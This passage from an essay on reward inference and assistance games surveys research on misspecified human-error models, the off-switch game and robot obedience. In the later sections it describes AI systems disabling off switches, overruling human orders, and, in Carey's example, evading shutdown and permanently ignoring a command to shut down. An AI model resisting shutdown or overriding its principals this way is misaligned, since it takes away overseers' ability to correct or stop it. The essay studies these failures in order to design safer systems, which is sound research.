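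| Cheaper beach and pier, dearer boat | $43 ($40 to $43) | $19 |

Based on the log-sum estimates, a government that had to ban one kind of boat would clearly choose to ban charter boats. The flexible estimates imply that the two bans would cause about the same welfare loss. They also imply that a charter boat ban would hurt the poor more than the rich, while the log-sum estimates imply that it would hurt the rich more.

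Both figures are hard to believe, however. The calculation behind the $588 average loss stops at the highest price in the data, and nobody in the sample faced a price above $843 for any kind of fishing. A loss that large would require about 70% of people to choose a charter boat, averaged over all prices in that range. In the sample, only 38% chose one, at an average price of $84. The demand curves are cubic formulas that are not constrained to fall with price or to stay between 0 and 1, so they can be badly wrong at high prices, where there are few observations. The log-sum figure of $1,212 looks no more plausible. The comparison shows that the functional form can change the estimate by a factor of two, but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

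Sellers rarely charge a price at which nobody buys, so the analyst usually sees only part of the demand curve and gets a lower bound on the welfare loss. Prices must also be unrelated to people's tastes, or the analyst must correct for the connection. If an option changes in quality instead of price, choice probabilities generally determine only a range for the welfare effect. If people care about what others choose, as with a fashionable school, the data needed to predict demand are not enough to calculate welfare, as Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya show in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*.

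All of these results rest on revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what is best for them. Someone who picks plan B because she wrongly thinks it covers more doctors will keep picking it when the price goes up by $50, and the area under the demand curve will include $50 of value that comes from her mistake. Estimating welfare without assuming a particular error distribution removes the $6 difference between logit and probit, and much larger errors of the same kind, but it doesn't remove the $72 difference between treating the error term as tastes and treating it as mistakes.

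### Noise to average away or a preference to serve

Developers of reward models face the same choice whenever raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A logit model with a scale of one gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's. The table shows the average value of three ways to use this result, relative to giving everyone B.

| What the system does | If the 30% made mistakes | If the 30% have different tastes |
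|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone A | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, at random | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gives each person the answer she would pick | 0.59 | 1.20 |

If 0.85 is the right average, a system that must give everyone the same answer should give A, whether the minority has different tastes or was mistaken. The average may be wrong, because a pooled logit model gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. The distinction between tastes and mistakes matters once the system can adapt to its users, because personalising adds 0.35 if the minority has different tastes and loses 0.26 if it was mistaken.

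The middle row is worse than the first in both cases, yet a language model will behave this way if it starts out equally likely to give either answer and trains on this reward with a drift penalty of one. It gives the two answers in the same proportions as the raters chose them, but this doesn't serve the people who disagree, because most of the users who get B don't want it.

The subject of the question gives some indication of whether a minority choice reflects a mistake or a real preference. If 30% of raters prefer a flawed proof, they have probably missed the error, while 30% who prefer a longer explanation may well want one. Asking the same person twice doesn't settle the matter, because mistaken beliefs can persist. An employee who wrongly believes that one health plan covers more doctors, for example, will give the same answer next week.

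Handel and Kolstad made progress by asking employees what they knew about the plans. A developer could similarly give a sample of raters a list of the factual errors in both answers and ask them to choose again. Raters who switch to A had probably overlooked an error, while those who still choose B are more likely to want something that A doesn't give them.

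## How far a wrong error model misleads an agent that acts for people

People can question a welfare estimate before anyone acts on it. An agent that infers what someone wants and then acts on the inference leaves less time to catch a mistake. The harm from a wrong error model depends on how far it distorts the inferred reward and whether that distortion changes what the agent does.

### When a small error stays small

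Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct estimate of her rewards. Their learner assumes a model of how she acts that differs from the one she follows, then picks the reward parameters that make her observed actions most likely under the assumed model. They measured the difference between the two models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and estimated parameters.

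Their first theorem, a discouraging one, applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that limit in every situation but whose parameters are estimated with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This happens even though the observed actions are the ones that person was most likely to take.

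An example based on one in their appendix shows how this can happen. Someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes whether she likes high numbers (θ near 1) or low ones (θ near 0). She is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a number in an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth of a unit wide. This quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the Boltzmann model describes her almost perfectly. But if she picks 0.9, the quirk is by far the best explanation, so a learner that doesn't know about it concludes that she likes high numbers when she actually likes low ones.

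Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points that end up in the data, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their second theorem excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The likelihood then has a single clear peak, and a small change in behaviour can't move it far. The result is

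expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average is over the situations the person actually gets into.

The guarantee can still be weak if c is small. In a logit choice between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, c is 0.20 if the weight on that feature lies between −1 and 1, and the squared error is at most about 10 times the divergence. If the weight can be as large as 6, c falls to 0.0025 and the bound rises to about 800 times the divergence, because near-certain choices reveal little about the strength of a preference. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

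Only loose bounds on the divergence have been derived for two specific biases. For example, suppose a person with four possible actions multiplies rewards one step away by 0.90, the learner assumes 0.95, and no reward is larger than 1. The bound on the divergence is then 80, which is too large to be reassuring in practice.

The experiments are more encouraging, since small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward in both settings tested. The first setting was three small gridworlds, where the learner had to estimate the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated person could also stop at a waypoint worth 1 or get trapped in lava, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, and others discounted future rewards too heavily. The second setting was Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the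 learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from people who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 real people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's model from near-optimal flying to the imitated policy, its estimate of the landing pad's position became more accurate. This was a favourable test, because the learner had only one number to estimate and each change brought the model closer to how people actually flew. A researcher who adds one bias to a model but leaves out another cannot be sure of getting closer to the truth.

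### When a tiny error is enough

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They asked which errors a learner can make and still rank every possible policy correctly, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can get only β wrong. A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant.

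If the learner only needs to identify the best policies, the Boltzmann model works for a much wider range of behavior. It works whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, which includes someone who makes careless mistakes at a fixed rate. But even this weaker guarantee fails, in general, if the learner is wrong about how the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to.

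This result requires exact agreement, so it leaves open whether a slightly wrong discount rate leads to a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this question by measuring the distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount rate or the assumed consequences of actions.

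Their example of a detour helps to explain why. Suppose someone can go straight to her destination, which is worth 0, or make a stop that brings a reward of r₁ now and r₂ one step later. She multiplies the later reward by 0.95, and her choices show that the stop is worth 5 to her. A learner that knows her discount factor can pick any of the many pairs of rewards that satisfy r₁ + 0.95r₂ = 5.

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 will instead infer rewards that satisfy r₁ + 0.90r₂ = 5. One possibility is 185 now and −200 later. At her real discount factor of 0.95, that stop would be worth 185 − 190 = −5, so the inferred rewards imply that she should avoid a stop she wants to make. If the learner assumes 0.949, which is almost right, rewards of 9,495 and −10,000 lead to the same reversal.

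The mistake does no harm as long as the agent plans in the same surroundings with the same wrong factor, because it still values the stop at 5. It becomes harmful when a designer corrects the factor or when the agent uses the inferred rewards somewhere with different delays.

A learner can also misread people's preferences if it is wrong about the consequences of their actions. Suppose a floor is so slippery that a step to the right ends directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One person gets a reward of 1 in all three cases. Another gets −1 for moving directly right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so they behave the same way on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes as intended, the first wants to go right and the second doesn't. A learner that mistakes the slippery floor for a dry one will be wrong about at least one of the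 two people.

### Why both sets of results can be true

Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues bound the average error under conditions that rule out the worst cases. The detour example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose we know that no reward is above 100 or below -100. With an assumed discount factor of 0.949, the inferred rewards must value the stop at between 4.9 and 5.1 at her real discount factor. With an assumed factor of 0.90, the range is 0 to 10. With these limits, the error shrinks as the assumed factor gets closer to the real one, because the extreme rewards that caused the reversal are no longer possible.

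Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that the second assumption is usually false and that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret. They also criticise the squared distance between parameters. If someone's rewards are all close to zero, reversing all their signs barely changes this distance but reverses every recommendation. Their own measure has the opposite weakness. It rescales reward functions to a common size, so reversing a slight preference counts as much as reversing a strong one.

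A designer can therefore rely on the more optimistic results only if she has good reasons to restrict the rewards the learner considers. Observing the same person in more than one environment also helps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues showing that this leaves fewer reward functions that fit the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate also point out that most of these methods assume people discount exponentially, by a constant factor per step, although behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic.

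### Asking or acting

An assistance agent can act as well as observe. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) define an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The assistant does well by working out what the person wants and helping her get it, so it has a reason to ask questions and wait for more evidence.

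An assistant needs an error model to interpret what a person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the assistant learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. If she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh them against its own uncertainty about whether the action would do harm.

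Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth 1 to her with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40 on average. If it asks, she approves an action worth U with the logit probability F(βU), so asking is worth

0.8 × F(β) − 0.4 × F(−2β)

With β at 2, she approves the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time. With β at 0.25, the figures are 56% and 38%.

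| | Person with β = 2 | Person with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ask first | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The robot should ask if β is above about 0.53. If it assumes 0.25 when β is really 2, it acts without asking and loses 0.30. If it assumes 2 when β is really 0.25, it asks someone who is little help and loses 0.10. The loss from underestimating the person is three times as large here, but that depends on the robot's beliefs. If the action were good with probability 0.95, the robot would lose only 0.10 by ignoring a perfect judge, but 0.43 by consulting someone who answers at random.

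The type of error matters as well as its size. Suppose a second person makes the wrong decision 42% of the time, whatever the stakes. Asking her is also worth 0.30, so the robot can't use that value to tell her from the person with β at 0.25. Now multiply the stakes by ten. Acting is worth 4.0. Asking is worth 7.4 if her errors are logit, because she makes far fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but only 3.0 if her error rate is fixed. A robot that learned about her from small decisions could therefore make the wrong choice about a large one.

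Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s²:

gain from asking = s² × average slope of her approval curve − |m| × chance that she overrules the robot

The slope measures how strongly her approval responds to the action's value. The second term is how much value would be lost by asking if her answers were unrelated to the action's value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler's pressing the switch would be weak evidence about its driving.

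The formula also shows that a robot has more reason to ask when it is less certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, under several models of imperfect rationality, a robot with no uncertainty would disable its off switch. But making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot asked more readily but was less useful when it was less certain than the evidence justified, especially if it had many actions to choose from. Their model also leaves out other sources of information, which a robot might use to decide for itself after disabling the switch.

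### When an agent should disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and can follow or ignore each one. If the person always gives the best order, the robot should obey. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by learning what she wants from all her orders and occasionally overruling one. If she makes more mistakes, this advantage is eventually larger, but the robot takes longer to gain it.

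The effect of a wrong β depends on how the robot learns. Suppose it starts out 80% sure that someone prefers the fast route to the scenic one, and whichever route she prefers is worth 1 more to her than the other. She orders the scenic route. If the robot assumes that β is 2, the probability that she prefers the scenic route rises from 20% to 65%, and it obeys. If it assumes that β is 0.25, the probability rises only to 24%, and it takes the fast route anyway.

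A robot that uses maximum likelihood has no prior beliefs for the order to overcome, so it obeys in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in known features, a wrong β never changes this robot's actions, because it multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number. The Bayesian robot performs best with the right β but is vulnerable to a wrong one.

The same cancellation can keep a wrong β from affecting a robot's decision about whether to ask. If the robot estimated the values of 1 and −2 from the person's earlier choices, using the same wrong β, it would still predict her approvals correctly and would misjudge the values of acting and asking by the same factor. The errors no longer cancel if asking also takes her time or money that the robot measures separately, or if she is more careful in some kinds of decision than in others.

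A wrong list of features is more dangerous than a wrong β. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, a maximum likelihood robot that was missing some features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

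They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, then checks for each one whether it would have chosen the same action if it had seen only that order. With the right features it almost always would, since some set of preferences usually makes the ordered action the best choice. If it often would have chosen differently, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

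### When the error model is not the problem

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a sound model of human error can't protect people from mistakes elsewhere in the system. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) In one example, a safe action has a reward of 1 and a risky one has a reward of 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows its value. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ.

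The faulty system expects 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. When θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens only 5% of the time, but the loss outweighs everything the system could earn in the other cases. An option to shut down for a payoff of 0 doesn't help, because the faulty system always expects more than 0 from the risky action.

If the designers instead force the system to obey shutdown commands, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one. This earns her 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can reach the same outcome by a route where the command doesn't work, it takes that route. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no reason to avoid or remove it.

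### Choosing a human model in Minecraft

Assistance games had mostly involved a handful of possible goals until Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to work out what she is building from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person for it to help, so they compared eight models of human behavior.

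Two of the models assume that people pursue the goal efficiently. One uses the PPO algorithm with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other uses AlphaZero, a planning algorithm. Three models imitate recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The last three, called piKL, combine imitation with planning. The table shows how well four of the models predicted people who were building alone, and how quickly those models built houses themselves.

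| Human model | Prediction loss | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

A loss of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it about 5 in a million, which is lower than if it had treated all of the roughly 20,000 possible actions as equally likely. Boltzmann rationality can therefore fail badly when nobody fits the noise to real behaviour. This doesn't rule out the assumption in general, since a version with more noise might have predicted better.

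The imitation models predicted individual moves best, but their small errors accumulated and they built far too slowly. The piKL models predicted almost as well and built at a realistic speed. Models that used earlier moves also predicted better than models that used only the current state. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this history lets a single model represent people of different skill, because a builder's first few moves indicate how skilled they are.

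The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants on both of the study's measures, how much of the house got built and how many actions the simulated person took. The assistant they chose, trained with the piKL model in the table, reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house.

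Real participants also needed fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. But they didn't try assistants trained with the other human models, so we can't tell from this study how much less an assistant trained with a worse model would have helped them.

### Limiting the damage

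One remedy is to estimate β instead of assuming it. Choices reveal only β multiplied by the gap in value, so the agent needs some decisions where it already knows the gap. The robot in the asking example could propose a few actions that it knows are worth −2. A person with a β of 2 would refuse each one 98% of the time, and a person with a β of 0.25 would refuse 62% of the time. Five refusals in a row would favour a β of 2 over 0.25 by about 10 to 1. The estimate will mislead the robot, though, if these test decisions are easier for the person than the ones that matter.

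The agent can also average over both possible values of β. It should then ask whenever the probability that β is 2 exceeds about 25%, because failing to consult a good judge does more harm than consulting a poor one. Starting from 10%, it would begin asking after three correct refusals, compared with five if it always adopted the more likely value. The agent should consider different types of error as well as different values of β, since a logit model and a fixed error rate can lead it to opposite decisions when the stakes rise.

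Any set of candidates may leave out the truth, so the agent also needs a way to notice when none of them fits. Milli and colleagues' test does this for missing features, but Carey describes a system that would pass a test of predictive accuracy and still fail. Suppose the system records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly as long as she keeps choosing the good one, then take control and choose the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the system will permanently ignore her command to do so.

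Developers can also test an assistant with human models other than the one used to train it, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. If the assistant works only with the model it trained with, it has probably learned that model's quirks. But this test can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, so developers also need to try the assistant with real people, starting with tasks where its actions are easy to undo.
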